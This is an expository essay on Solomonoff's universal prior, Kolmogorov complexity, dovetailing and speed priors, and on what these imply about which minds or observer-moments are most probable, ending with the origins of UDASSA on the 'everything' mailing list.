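# Simplicity priors over minds: what Solomonoff's universal prior implies about which minds are most probable

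## Programs, universal machines and the universal prior

A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and a simplicity prior gives more probability to things with shorter descriptions. The best-known simplicity prior is the universal prior, which the American mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the early 1960s. It gives each finite string of 0s and 1s the probability that a general-purpose computer outputs it when a fair coin chooses each bit of the computer's program. Strings with short programs are therefore much more probable than strings that have only long ones.

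Solomonoff wanted to predict how a sequence of data will continue. Later writers applied his prior to minds. If the state of a mind can be written as a string of bits, the prior assigns that string a probability, and we can ask which minds are most probable. One conclusion these writers point towards is that the simplest mind is the one that the simplest general-purpose computation produces. Stating this claim precisely requires a few concepts from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of programs.

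### Strings and machines

A bit string is a finite sequence of 0s and 1s, such as 01101. Anything a computer can store can be encoded as a bit string, including a program, which is a string that a machine reads as instructions.

The standard model of such a machine is the one Alan Turing described in 1936. It has a tape divided into cells, a head that reads or writes one cell at a time, and a finite list of rules. Each rule specifies what the machine does and which internal state it enters next, given its current state and the symbol under its head. The machine halts when no rule applies. Turing based the design on a person doing sums on squared paper. Bédard (2025) recounts in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that a "computer" in 1936 was a person who calculates, and that the machine's internal states replace what Turing called the person's "states of mind". Turing argued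 that a finite number of states is enough, because among infinitely many some would be too similar to tell apart. He was writing about calculation and made no claim about experience, but the idea that a mind is in one of finitely many states at any given moment lets later writers encode minds as strings.

A Turing machine's rules form a finite list, so we can write them as bits and number all the Turing machines. A universal machine takes any machine's number and an input, and does what that machine would have done with the input. It can therefore run any program that any other computer can run, given a suitable translation. There are infinitely many universal machines, and some look nothing like a computer. Bédard's list of universal systems includes Python, the typesetting language TeX, the video game Minecraft, and Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed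 rule. To measure the length of programs, we have to choose one universal machine, called the reference machine. Researchers disagree about how much this choice matters.

### Why programs must be prefix-free

If a coin flip decides each bit, a particular program p of length |p| comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), so a three-bit program has probability 1/8. Solomonoff's idea was to get the probability of an output by adding up these probabilities over all the programs that produce it. This doesn't work without modification, because the sum is infinite.

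Bédard shows why, using a program q that makes the machine print x and ignore whatever comes after q on the tape. If q followed by any further bits also counts as a program for x, then there are 2^n such programs with n extra bits, each with 2^(−n) times q's probability, so their probabilities add up to q's. This holds for every n, so the total over all n is infinite.

Leonid Levin and Gregory Chaitin found the remedy in the 1970s. The machine must read its program from left to right and halt exactly on the last bit, with no blank or end marker to show where the program ends. No program can then be the beginning of another, because the machine would halt at the end of the shorter one and never read the rest. A set of strings with this property is called prefix-free. For example, the set {0, 10, 110, 111} is prefix-free, so a reader can split the stream 0111010110 into members of the set in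 only one way, as 0, 111, 0, 10 and 110. The set {0, 01, 011} is not prefix-free, because 0 begins both of the other strings.

Kraft's inequality says that the sum of 2^(−length) over all members of a prefix-free set never exceeds 1. (In the example, 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 is exactly 1.) To see why, match each string with the interval of numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary digits start with that string. A three-bit string, for example, covers an interval of length 1/8. Two intervals overlap only if one string begins the other, so the intervals of a prefix-free set don't overlap, and their total length can't exceed 1.

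A program that contains a string of n bits must now also encode where the string ends, which makes the program only slightly longer. Gács (2021), in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*, puts the addition at about 2 log₂ n bits, or about 40 bits for a million-bit string.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal prior

Write U for the reference machine and U(p) = x when program p makes it output x and halt. The Kolmogorov complexity of x is the length of the shortest such program:

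K(x) = the smallest |p| for which U(p) = x

Kolmogorov complexity is named after Andrei Kolmogorov, though Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin each developed the idea independently in the mid-1960s. According to Bédard, Solomonoff wanted a theory of induction, Kolmogorov a theory of information, and Chaitin a definition of randomness.

The universal prior counts every program for x and not only the shortest:

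m(x) = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p for which U(p) = x

This is the probability that the machine outputs x when a fair coin flip supplies each new bit of its program, as *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012) explains for prefix-free machines in general. By Kraft's inequality, the values of m(x) over all strings add up to at most 1, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes. The sum is in fact less than 1 because some sequences of coin flips start a computation that never ends, so mathematicians call m a semimeasure.

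Two theorems make these definitions usable. The coding theorem, which Levin proved, ties m(x) to K(x): there is a constant c, the same for every string, such that

2^(−K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ c · 2^(−K(x))

The left half is immediate, since the shortest program is one of the terms in the sum. The right half is less obvious. It rules out a string that has no very short program but still gets a large probability from a huge number of longer ones. The proof relies on a fact stated in this form in *A Geometric Coding Theorem* (2026): if k programs of length n all produce x, then some program of length about n − log k also produces x, up to a constant. So if 1,024 different programs of 500 bits output the same string, there must be another of roughly 490 bits, plus the constant. The shorter program can be constructed using a machine that runs all programs in parallel and keeps a running total of the probability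 that each output has gathered. Whenever an output's total grows enough, the machine assigns it a new, shorter codeword. Kraft's inequality guarantees that the machine never runs out of codewords. A description of this machine, which has a fixed length, followed by the codeword for x is a program for x.

The invariance theorem concerns the reference machine. If K₁ and K₂ are the complexities that two universal machines give, then for every x

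|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C

where C depends on the two machines and not on x. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, prove it by way of compilers. Take Java and Lisp as the two languages, and suppose that a Lisp program which translates and runs Java takes 100,000 bits. Then any string with a Java program of some length has a Lisp program at most 100,000 bits longer, namely the translator followed by the Java program. The same argument works in the other direction. In terms of probability, a change of reference machine multiplies or divides m(x) by at most a fixed factor. The theorem does need machines that accept a foreign program unchanged behind a fixed translator. Bédard points out that one can build wasteful universal machines which accept an input only as a long row of 1s, and for these the bound fails.

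For descriptions that come in parts, it is useful to define K(y|x) as the length of the shortest program that outputs y when the machine is also given x. Describing x and y together takes K(x) bits for x plus, up to a constant, the number of bits needed to produce y once the machine has the shortest program for x. If a very short program can compute y from x, the second part is small.

### A million bits, with and without a pattern

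A string of 01 repeated 500,000 times and a record of a million fair coin tosses are both a million bits long. As outcomes of coin tossing, each has probability 2^(−1,000,000). Gács begins his notes with a version of this puzzle. A hundred heads in a row is as probable as any other sequence of a hundred tosses, yet nobody who saw it would attribute it to chance. Under the universal prior, the coin tosses determine the program instead of the output, so the first string, which a short program can print, is almost certainly far more probable than the second.

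A program for the alternating string needs an instruction to repeat 01 and the number of repetitions, 500,000. The number takes fewer than 30 bits in prefix-free form. The length of the instruction depends on the reference machine; suppose the whole program is 200 bits long.

One program for the coin-toss string contains the string itself and copies it out. By Gács's estimate, its length is 1,000,000 bits plus about 40, plus a constant. Few strings have a much shorter program, because there are fewer than 2^m programs shorter than m bits and each outputs at most one string. Grünwald and Vitányi conclude that fewer than one in 2^k strings of a given length can be shortened by more than k bits. With k = 20, that is fewer than one string in a million, so the coin-toss string almost certainly has a complexity of at least 999,980 bits.

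By the coding theorem, the odds between the two strings are then about 2^(−200) to 2^(−1,000,000), so the alternating string is more probable by a factor of roughly 2^(999,800), or 1 followed by about 301,000 zeros. The guess of 200 bits hardly matters, because a 1,000-bit program would lower the exponent by less than a tenth of one per cent.

These odds compare the alternating string with one particular patternless string, not with all patternless strings together. Every one of the 2^(1,000,000) strings of this length has a program that consists of a copying instruction, the number 1,000,000 and then the string. Suppose that the instruction and the number together take 200 bits. Each of these programs then has probability 2^(−1,000,200), and together they have a total probability of 2^(−200), the same as the alternating string alone. So the most probable million-bit string is simple, but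 a million-bit string drawn from the universal prior may well have no pattern. Similarly, the simplest mind could be the most probable single mind while most of the probability goes to complicated ones.

### Solomonoff induction

Solomonoff's method of prediction gives every program a weight of 2^(−length), drops those whose output contradicts the data so far, and averages the remaining programs' predictions of the next bit in proportion to their weights. Suppose the data are 0101 and there are only three programs. A 9-bit program prints 0s for ever, a 10-bit program alternates 0 and 1 for ever, and a 14-bit program prints 0101 and then only 1s. The 9-bit program is dropped because its second bit is wrong. The other two fit the data, and the 10-bit program has 16 times the weight of the 14-bit one, so the next bit is 0 with a probability of 16/17, or about 94 per cent. Gács describes the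 procedure both as a mathematical form of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest rule that fits, and as an application of Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given evidence.

m(x) leaves out programs that print forever, because they never halt, so prediction usually relies on a close relative, M(x). *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines M(x) as the probability that the machine's output *starts with* x. The predicted probability that y follows x is then M(xy)/M(x). Gács gives the example of a sequence of decimal digits in which every second digit comes from π and the others are drawn at random. Even with no advance information about this pattern, the forecasts for the digits of π approach certainty as the sequence grows, and the forecasts at the random places approach one in ten for each digit.

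More generally, for any computable way P of assigning probabilities to data, M(x) is at least 2^(−L) times P(x), where L is the length of the shortest program for P and is the same for every x. Lang's *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses a bound of this type to show that if a computable process generates the data, the method's total expected error over an endless run is finite. The total is smaller the more weight the prior initially gives that process. No program can compute the prior exactly, so the method remains an ideal.

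### Three meanings of "a mind"

The probability of a mind under this prior depends on which string or program represents the mind. The literature uses "mind" for at least three different things, and their probabilities may differ.

The word "mind" can mean an *observer-moment*, which is the state of a mind at one moment, encoded as a string of bits. This sense fits the definitions most directly, because an observer-moment x has a probability m(x), which some writers call its measure. The question is then which experiences one should expect to be having. A short program for x can compute a whole universe and then pick out the mind inside it, instead of building the mind piece by piece. Lang makes this point about prediction. People see only a small part of the universe, so a hypothesis about their data has to describe both the universe and where they are in space and time. He adds that nobody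 knows how to relate felt experience to strings of symbols, a difficulty that affects everything built on this sense of the word. The choice of encoding is part of the set-up, like the choice of reference machine.

A mind can also be an *agent*, a program that takes in observations and acts on them. No single output string captures how an agent behaves over all the inputs it might receive, so the question is how short a program can be and still behave intelligently. The coding theorem may be less helpful for agents than for strings. It holds for strings because one can run programs and see which of them print x. No general procedure can determine whether two programs behave alike on every possible input, and Lang thinks the theorem probably fails for behaviours for this reason, though he has no proof. If he is right, a type of behaviour could be easy to hit upon with random code even though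 no short program produces it, because a vast number of long programs do.

Lastly, people propose a mind as the *cause of the world*, such as a god, a designer or a programmer who runs the universe as a simulation. Solomonoff induction treats this hypothesis like any other, by comparing the shortest program that contains such a mind and derives the observed data from it with the shortest program that produces the data without one. The length of an English explanation is a poor guide to which program is shorter. "Someone wanted it that way" is a short sentence, but the reference machine has no built-in human concepts, so the program must specify the mind, its desire and how that desire leads to the data.

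The same being can have very different complexities in the three senses. Suppose an agent with a 10,000-bit program watches a million coin tosses and remembers them all. Its complexity as an agent is still 10,000 bits. Its observer-moment at the end has a complexity of at least about a million bits, because the tosses can be recovered from it. The hypothesis that this agent made a world has a complexity of 10,000 bits plus however many are needed to get from what the agent does to what people in that world observe.

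## The argument from the simplest general-purpose computation

No publication appears to make the full argument from the universal prior to the claim that the simplest mind comes from the simplest general-purpose computation. The steps are in separate papers in computer science and physics, and the version below is a reconstruction.

1. A mind has an exact encoding, either as a finite string of bits or as a process that a computer can run.
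2. The prior probability of a mind is the probability that the universal prior gives its encoding.
3. Run time costs nothing, so a program that takes a trillion years has the same weight as a program of equal length that takes a second.
4. A short general-purpose computation eventually produces every mind that any computer could produce.

The conclusion is that the simplest computation of this kind produces the simplest mind. By the coding theorem, the simplest mind is also the most probable one, to within a constant factor. Premise 3 is already part of premise 2, because m(x) depends on the length of programs, not their running time. It has its own number because one could keep the other premises and choose a prior that penalizes long running times.

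### Where the premises come from

The physicist Markus Müller (2017), in *Law without law*, represents an observer's state as a finite bit string, which he suggests imagining as a raw dump of everything in a brain at one moment, including unconscious memories. In *Algorithmic Idealism* (2026) he gives a reason for thinking a finite string is enough. People function robustly, which they could hardly do if everything depended on extremely fine physical detail, so such detail probably doesn't matter to who they are or what they experience. He presents this as an assumption and cites a rival proposal, by D'Ariano and Faggin, that quantum states are central to consciousness. If they are right, a classical bit string omits something central to consciousness, and premise 1 fails for strings.

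In *A Computer Scientist's View of Life, the Universe, and Everything* (1997), Jürgen Schmidhuber makes the much stronger assumption that the whole universe is computable, with time that advances in steps and a state that takes finitely many bits to describe at each step. Brains are then computable too. He infers that bringing a dead person back is a technological problem, which would require recording the person's brain connections and synapses and loading them into a large enough computer.

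Premise 2 has less support. Schmidhuber applies the universal prior to the histories of universes, not to minds. Our universe's history so far could have come from a short program, so he concludes that it probably did, and that we can hope the universe will stay regular. Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, similarly assumes that a randomly chosen program on a universal machine generates us and our world. Müller comes closest to a prior over minds, but his postulate concerns what an observer will experience next. It makes a move from state x to state y more probable the more compressible y is, given x. This probability is an objective chance, not a belief, so an insect crawling over the edge of a table has a large chance of experiencing a fall next even if it has no beliefs. One can accept this rule without accepting a ranking of all possible minds,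 so premise 2 goes further than any of these three authors.

Premise 3 is explicit in Schmidhuber's 1997 paper. He imagines a "Great Programmer" who runs every possible universe on one computer and doesn't worry about how long it takes. The inhabitants can't tell how long it takes either, because they live by their own local time. If the computer spends a billion years on the step between two of their thoughts, they notice no gap. This is a good reason to think that a slow computation would give its inhabitants the same experiences as a fast one, but a weaker reason to think that the two are equally probable. Schmidhuber later proposed a prior under which they are not.

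### A program for all universes

Premise 4 also comes from the 1997 paper. A universal machine computes nothing of interest without a program, so a computation that is to produce every mind has to supply the programs as well. Schmidhuber interleaves the programs, a method called dovetailing, because if they ran one after another, the first one that never halts would block all the later ones. The machine lists all programs and gives program 1 every second step, program 2 every second one of the remaining steps, and so on. Program 1 runs at steps 1, 3, 5 and onwards, program 2 at steps 2, 6, 10 and onwards, and program 3 at steps 4, 12, 20 and onwards. Program 10 first runs at step 512 and then once every 1,024 steps, but every program gets as many steps as it needs if the machine runs for long enough.

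The dovetailer has to contain a rule for listing programs, an interpreter that can execute them and a schedule for alternating between them. The dovetailer's length doesn't depend on what the programs do. If universes are computable, it runs all of them, along with any minds inside them.

Schmidhuber concludes that a program for all universes can be shorter than a program for ours. Almost all individual histories are incompressible, for the same reason that almost all long strings are, so a program for an arbitrarily chosen history has to be about as long as the history itself. The dovetailer is short because it runs every history and so doesn't have to specify one. Schmidhuber is especially interested in universes with simple laws and random noise. Suppose the laws take 1,000 bits and the noise adds a million random bits. A program for one particular history has to include the noise, so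 it takes about 1,001,000 bits. A program that runs the laws with every possible million-bit noise sequence needs little more than the 1,000 bits. Schmidhuber notes that this resembles the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the world.

In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber compares this with the set of real numbers, which is much simpler than most of its members. Most real numbers have no finite description, yet it is easy to write a program that computes every finite beginning of every real number.

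Whether the program for a single universe is shorter than the dovetailer, which computes all universes, depends on the universe. Schmidhuber's own example of a very regular universe is an endless row of commas, where each comma marks the end of an empty state. Its program may well be shorter than the dovetailer, but he points out that such a universe is too simple for anything in it to learn, so the simplest computation of all doesn't help the argument. The dovetailer is far shorter than a program for our universe alone if our universe's apparent noise is truly random. But if a short subroutine produces the noise, the program for our universe might be short too, and either program could be the shorter one.

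### Picking one mind out

The dovetailer produces every computable mind from a program of perhaps a few hundred bits, but this doesn't mean that each mind has a program that short. A mind x gets its weight m(x) from programs that output x and then halt, whereas the dovetailer outputs everything and never halts. Turning it into a program for x requires adding instructions that select x. The sources above don't calculate how many bits these instructions take, but the answer follows from the definition of K(x).

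Suppose we number the programs in order of length, and alphabetically within each length, starting with the empty program as number 1. The program 0 is then number 2, the program 1 is number 3 and the program 00 is number 4. In binary, a program's number is always a 1 followed by the program itself, so these four numbers are 1, 10, 11 and 100. The program 01101, for example, has the number 101101, which is 45 in decimal. An instruction to run the dovetailer and output the result of program number 45 must contain the number 45, so it contains the whole of the program 01101.

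If the shortest program for x has K(x) bits, selecting its output from the dovetailer therefore takes

K(x) + c bits

where c is the length of the dovetailer and the selection instruction, and is the same for every x. One might hope for a shorter address, such as the step at which x appears or its position on the output tape. No address can be much shorter. Whatever form it takes, the address together with the dovetailer is a program for x, and by definition no program for x has fewer than K(x) bits.

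The dovetailer runs every mind, but it doesn't give any of them a shorter program. Suppose that the dovetailer takes 300 bits, including the selection instruction, and that the shortest program for some mind takes 50,000 bits. Producing that mind through the dovetailer then takes 50,300 bits, so this program has 2^(−300) times the weight of the direct one.

Schmidhuber makes the same point in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* with the number Ω, the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. No program computes the digits of Ω in the ordinary way. A program that computes everything still outputs the first n digits of Ω after on the order of n · 2^n steps, but Schmidhuber says it does so only because it also outputs so many other strings, and there is no fast way to tell which one is right.

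In the talk *In the beginning was the code*, published by The Kurzweil Library, Schmidhuber argues that a program for a universe like ours but without you is probably much longer than the program that includes you. He takes this to mean that each person's life is indispensable to the whole. A more modest explanation for the extra length is that the program has to specify which person to remove, much as a program that outputs only you has to specify which person to keep.

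Running every program doesn't supply a prior by itself, so it doesn't make selection unnecessary. A mind's probability could be defined as its share of the dovetailer's work, but that share depends on the schedule. Under the schedule described above, program number k gets 2^(−k) of all the steps. A ten-bit program has a number of at least 1,024, so its share is at most 2^(−1,024). Schmidhuber's later schedule, which he calls FAST, works in phases. Phase i executes 2^(i − |p|) instructions of every program p that has at most i bits, so in phase 10 a three-bit program gets 128 instructions and a ten-bit program gets one. The ten-bit program's share is then about 2^(−10), which is the weight the universal prior would give it. Both schedules belong to short programs that run everything, but the probabilities they give this ten-bit program differ by a factor of at least 2^(1,014).

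### Searching for any mind

Selecting a particular mind is as expensive as describing it, but the argument concerns the simplest mind, whichever that is. This makes a different kind of program available. Suppose there is a recognizer, a program that decides whether a given string or process is a mind. We can then write a program that runs a generator such as the dovetailer, applies the recognizer to each thing the generator produces, outputs the first one that the recognizer accepts, and halts. The output is a mind, so the simplest mind can't be more complex than this:

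K(simplest mind) ≤ length of the generator + length of the recognizer + a small constant

As with selection, this bound follows from the definitions and is not a published result about minds. Suppose the generator takes 300 bits, including the constant, and the recognizer takes 10,000. Some mind then has a complexity of at most 10,300 bits, and the universal prior gives it a probability of at least 2^(−10,300). The length of the mind-state doesn't appear in the bound. If the search found a mind with a state of 10^15 bits, a program that copied the state out directly would need about 10^15 bits, but the mind's complexity would still be at most 10,300 bits.

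This is consistent with the finding that the dovetailer doesn't shorten any mind's shortest description. The mind that the search finds already had a short description, because the search program is itself a program for that mind. The method doesn't help specify a particular person. A recognizer that accepted only one person's state would, together with the generator, be a program for that state, so it would have to be almost as long as the state's shortest description. A recognizer can be short when the mind's state is long only if it accepts minds in general.

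In the example, the recognizer takes up 10,000 of the 10,300 bits, so the simplicity of the general-purpose computation hardly affects the total. Most of the uncertainty is about how briefly one can define a mind. If intelligence has a short formal definition, as some researchers have proposed, the recognizer for an intelligent mind might be short. But the total is only an upper bound on the complexity of the simplest mind. A 2,000-bit program might happen to produce a mind even if no test for minds is shorter than 10,000 bits. The simplest mind would then be far simpler than the bound suggests, though this method would still need at least 10,000 bits to find it.

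There may also be no recognizer, in which case there is no bound of this kind. A recognizer must accept at least one mind and never accept anything else. It can run forever on things that aren't minds, because the search can run all the tests in parallel and wait for one to accept. A careless recognizer would be worse than none, because the search stops at the first thing that passes the test. If the test looked for the sentence "I am thinking", the output would probably be a string that contains this sentence and little more.

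Schmidhuber's 1997 paper avoids the issue, because running all universes doesn't require recognizing what is in them. He says his Great Programmer needn't be very smart or able to recognize life. He also doubts that there is one correct test, since what one observer recognizes as life may look like noise to another. In his account, an observer recognizes another living thing when the two share information, meaning that a fairly short program can compute one life from the other. A recognizer built on this idea would have to contain a sample of the kind of life it looks for, and a sample detailed enough to pick out human beings could make the recognizer very long.

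In *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*, Schmidhuber uses something like a recognizer as a condition. He defines a function h(y) that equals 1 if the universe y contains a particular observer, such as yourself, and 0 if it doesn't. You know that you exist, so you can discard every universe with h(y) = 0, and Bayes' rule then gives each remaining universe a probability proportional to its prior. The length of a program for h doesn't affect these probabilities, because h describes what you know and is not part of the program that produces the universe. Similarly, the most probable mind, given that something is a mind, is the one with the largest m(x), however long the recognizer is. The recognizer's length matters only when we want to put an upper bound on the simplest mind's complexity without having found that mind.

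Müller needs no recognizer, since in his theory every finite bit string is the state of some conceivable observer. Combined with premise 2, this would make the simplest mind whichever string has the shortest program on the reference machine, perhaps the empty string. Müller accepts that most observer states have nothing to do with humans or animals. This is not a problem for his theory, which starts from the state an observer is already in, but it makes the conclusion of the argument about the simplest mind true and uninteresting. The conclusion is informative about minds in the usual sense only if the definition of a mind excludes most strings.

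### Whether a string is enough

The search needs a generator that eventually produces a mind, and a dovetailer may be more than it needs. *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* describes a simpler program, called ALPHABET, which lists all bit strings in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01 and so on. It only counts and never runs another program. If a mind is a finite string, it appears somewhere on this list, and we can attach the recognizer to ALPHABET instead of the dovetailer. The resulting bound is at least as good if ALPHABET is the shorter generator, which seems likely, since it needs no interpreter. General-purpose computation then drops out of the argument, and by the same reasoning the simplest mind would "come from" counting. (Counting also produces every incoherent state of mind, which is a problem for anyone who wants to explain why observers have orderly experiences.)

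Schmidhuber gives two reasons to prefer the dovetailer, but neither applies here. The first is that it is much faster, but premise 3 makes speed irrelevant. ALPHABET needs at least about n · 2^n steps to print a string of n 1s, whereas the dovetailer needs a number of steps proportional to n. The second is that the dovetailer can work on an infinite string bit by bit, while ALPHABET prints only finite ones. But the state of a mind at one moment is finite, so a finite string is enough.

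A defender of the argument can answer that a mind has to be a process in which each state leads to the next according to a rule. ALPHABET runs no such process, but it does print a full recording of every finite process, because the successive states written one after another form a string. The defender therefore has to hold that a recording is not a mind, even if it matches everything a mind goes through. One possible reason is that a running process follows a rule that determines what it would have done with different input, while a recording contains only what actually happened.

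If this is right, something in the search program has to run programs. It could be a dovetailer whose computations the recognizer inspects while they run. Alternatively, ALPHABET could list the texts of programs and the recognizer could run each one, but the recognizer would then need an interpreter, which would make it longer. Either way, the search needs general-purpose computation because the process that turns out to be a mind isn't specified in advance. The mind it finds needs much less. A special-purpose program that can compute only one mind would satisfy the requirement that a mind be a process, and if it were short enough, it would produce the simplest mind without being a general-purpose computation.

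The sources give little support to the view that a mind must be a process. Müller's observer states are strings, and Schmidhuber (1997) describes a life as part of the string that records a universe's history. Neither was arguing about the simplest mind, so neither had to settle whether a mind must be a process. The argument here depends on the answer, because general-purpose computation matters to it only if recordings don't count as minds.

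### A prior that charges for time

The search program in the example is short but extremely slow. To reach a mind-state of 10^15 bits by counting, it has to go through all the shorter strings first, and there are about 2^(10^15) of them. The universal prior doesn't penalize running time. Schmidhuber (2002) objects that it therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which doesn't match what people ordinarily mean by simple.

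His alternative is the speed prior, which he had already introduced in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. It rests on the postulate that the strings the most efficient method can't compute within t steps should have a total probability inversely proportional to t. He gives a random procedure with this property. The procedure tosses a coin until it comes up heads, then runs the machine with a limit of 2^i steps, where i is the number of tosses. Whenever the machine reads another bit of its program, a coin toss supplies the bit and the limit halves. The speed prior of x is, up to a constant factor, the probability that the machine prints a string starting with x before it reaches the limit.

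Consider a program p that needs t steps. The coin produces the right bits with probability 2^(−|p|). By the time the machine has read them all, the budget has halved |p| times, so it is large enough only if i is at least |p| + log₂ t, which has a probability of about 2^(−|p|)/t. Multiplying the two gives about 2^(−2|p|)/t. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, prove that this form is correct up to a constant factor, and they propose a variant that charges for each bit only once:

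Schmidhuber's speed prior ≈ the sum of 2^(−2|p|)/t over all programs p for x

The variant = the sum of 2^(−|p|)/t over all programs p for x

The variant penalizes doubling the run time as much as adding one bit to the program. Levin complexity is the smallest value, over programs p, of the combined penalty |p| + log₂ t, where |p| is the program's length in bits and t is its run time.

These priors can reverse which of two minds is more probable. Suppose mind A has a 500-bit program that takes 2^1,000 steps, and mind B has a 1,200-bit program that takes 2^50 steps, or about 10^15. If we count only these two programs, the penalties in bits are as follows, and each extra bit halves the probability.

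| Prior | Cost of A | Cost of B | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal prior | 500 | 1,200 | A, by a factor of 2^700 |
| Variant by Filan and colleagues | 500 + 1,000 = 1,500 | 1,200 + 50 = 1,250 | B, by a factor of 2^250 |
| Schmidhuber's speed prior | 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 | 2,400 + 50 = 2,450 | A, by a factor of 2^450 |

The variant ranks the fast mind first. Schmidhuber's own version doesn't, because it counts every bit of the program twice and so penalizes B's longer program more. The ranking therefore depends both on whether a prior penalizes run time and on how many bits of program length it treats as equivalent to a doubling of run time.

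The effect on the search is larger. Suppose the search uses the FAST schedule to find a mind x whose Levin complexity is L. Schmidhuber shows that FAST first produces x in phase L, after roughly 2^L steps. Under the variant, the search program's penalty is then 10,300 bits for its length plus about L bits for its run time, not counting the time that the recognizer takes. The penalty for running the best program for x directly is only L bits, so searching always has the higher penalty, and the recognizer no longer gives a bound on anything. Under Schmidhuber's version, searching can still have the lower penalty if the mind's own program is long, because a search replaces program length, which counts double, with run time, which doesn't. But the penalty still includes the search's 2^L steps, so the length of the recognizer isn't enough to show that some mind has a low penalty.

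Dropping premise 3 preserves much of Solomonoff's success at prediction. Filan and colleagues prove that the number of errors made by a predictor using their variant grows only logarithmically if a program can compute the sequence in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the sequence's length. For random data whose probabilities are similarly easy to estimate, the extra expected loss over n predictions is at most of the order of √(n log n). Both speed priors are also computable, unlike the universal prior, although neither is computable in polynomial time.

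Schmidhuber's positive argument for penalizing computation time is that whoever computes our universe probably has limited resources. He argues that an observer in such a universe should expect the fastest way of computing her to determine where she most probably finds herself. This argument has some force if someone really is running the programs. But if programs are only a device for measuring simplicity, there are no limited resources to consider, and the case for the speed prior has to rest on the intuition that something extremely hard to compute isn't simple.

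The speed prior has consequences that physicists could look for. It rules out true randomness, so some short, fast algorithm must determine when a neutron decays, perhaps one that links distant neutrons. It also implies that the probability that the universe will last 2^n times as long as it already has is at most 2^(−n), provided that its early states weren't much harder to compute than its later ones. Schmidhuber acknowledges that the first prediction goes against mainstream physics and that there was no evidence for it when he wrote, though he thought this might be because nobody had looked systematically. He also acknowledges that nobody knows in advance how long a search for the algorithm would take, so a failure to find one would be only weak evidence against the speed prior.

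## How hard a mind is to find inside a universe

The dovetailer runs every universe, so the address of a particular mind in its output is very long. A program for a single lawful universe produces much less output, so an address within it can be shorter. The shortest program for a human observer-moment may therefore have two parts. The first computes a universe containing the person. The second, called the locator, finds the person in that universe and outputs the observer-moment.

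### The two-part program

Suppose the first part takes u bits and the locator takes l bits. Both parts are prefix-free, so the machine can tell where one ends and the other begins. Leaving aside the few bits needed to join them, the whole program has u + l bits and adds 2^(−(u + l)) to the measure of the observer-moment x that it outputs. Other programs for x add to the measure too, so

m(x) ≥ 2^(−(u + l))

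If no other program for x is much shorter than this one, the coding theorem makes the two sides equal to within a constant factor, and the measure is about 2^(−(u + l)).

A locator has to specify a place and a time, pick out the physical events that matter there (perhaps the firing of neurons), and translate them into the chosen encoding. The place and time take few bits. The visible universe has room for about 10^83 brains, so choosing one brain-sized region takes about 277 bits, and choosing a tenth of a second out of 13.8 billion years takes another 62. The programmer Hal Finney, one of the view's main advocates, estimated about 300 bits for the place and guessed that the whole locator would need fewer than 1,000. His allowance for the translation is the least certain part, because nobody knows which physical events make up an experience. But he also guessed that an observer-moment contains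 gigabytes of information (one gigabyte is 8 billion bits). Even if he underestimated the locator by a factor of a million, it would still be shorter than a direct listing of the observer-moment.

If Ann and Ben live in a universe whose program is 2,000 bits long, and Ann's locator is 400 bits and Ben's is 410, then Ann's present moment has a measure of about 2^(−2,400) and Ben's about 2^(−2,410). Ann's measure is 2^10, or 1,024, times Ben's. The length of the universe's program doesn't affect this ratio, because they share the program. If measure is the probability of being someone, a person who knew only that they were Ann or Ben should be 99.9 per cent sure of being Ann.

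The length of the universe's program does matter when comparing minds in different universes. Suppose Cleo lives in a more complicated universe, with a program of 2,300 bits, but observers there are so conspicuous that her locator needs only 90 bits. Her total is 2,390 bits, and her measure is 1,024 times Ann's.

### From a mailing list to UDASSA

These ideas come mostly from internet discussions. In January 1998 the computer engineer Wei Dai set up a mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. In *ANNOUNCE: the "everything" mailing list*, Dai (1998) suggested topics for discussion, including what probability distribution one should have over the universe one is in. That June, in *possibilities for I and Q*, Dai (1998) listed four ways to define a probability over "observer-instants". The first gives each observer-instant, written as a finite string, a probability proportional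 to its weight under the universal prior. The second uses the programs that output observer-instants and gives the same probabilities for what one is observing now.

Dai's other two options start from worlds. One gives every observer-instant the full weight of its world. He immediately discarded it because very simple worlds that only count would contain huge numbers of observer-instants and dominate. The other divides a world's weight equally among its observer-instants. Dai noted that this is undefined for worlds with infinitely many of them, and that it is more sensitive than the first two options to what qualifies as an observer, because it requires counting observer-instants.

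Finney (2005), in *UD + ASSA*, gave the first option its name. UD is the universal distribution, or universal prior. ASSA is the absolute self-selection assumption, under which one should regard one's present observer-moment as a random selection from all observer-moments. The combination, now usually written UDASSA, is the view that one should expect to be an observer-moment in proportion to its weight under the universal prior. Finney suspected that two-part programs contribute most of the measure of observers like us. He also assumed that only information exists, so that people, universes and integers are all patterns of bits with a certain measure, but one can reason with the prior without accepting this.

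The computer scientist Paul Christiano independently proposed applying the simplicity prior directly to experiences in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* (2011). The usual approach is to choose a universe by its simplicity and then use some other principle to decide which of its inhabitants one is. Christiano later added a note that Dai had the idea first.

Around 2010, Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on Solomonoff induction, made a separate proposal for choosing between physical theories. Cosmologists have moved from an Earth-centred world to ever larger universes and multiverses, in which humans occupy ever more remote corners. Hutter argued that beyond some point this makes theories worse, because a theory in which everything happens somewhere doesn't predict what anyone will see. He therefore required a complete theory to describe where the observer is as well as the universe,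 and he preferred the theory for which these two descriptions had the smallest total length, u + l. Hutter used this total to choose between theories that fit one observer's data, whereas UDASSA uses the same sum to work out which observer one should expect to be.

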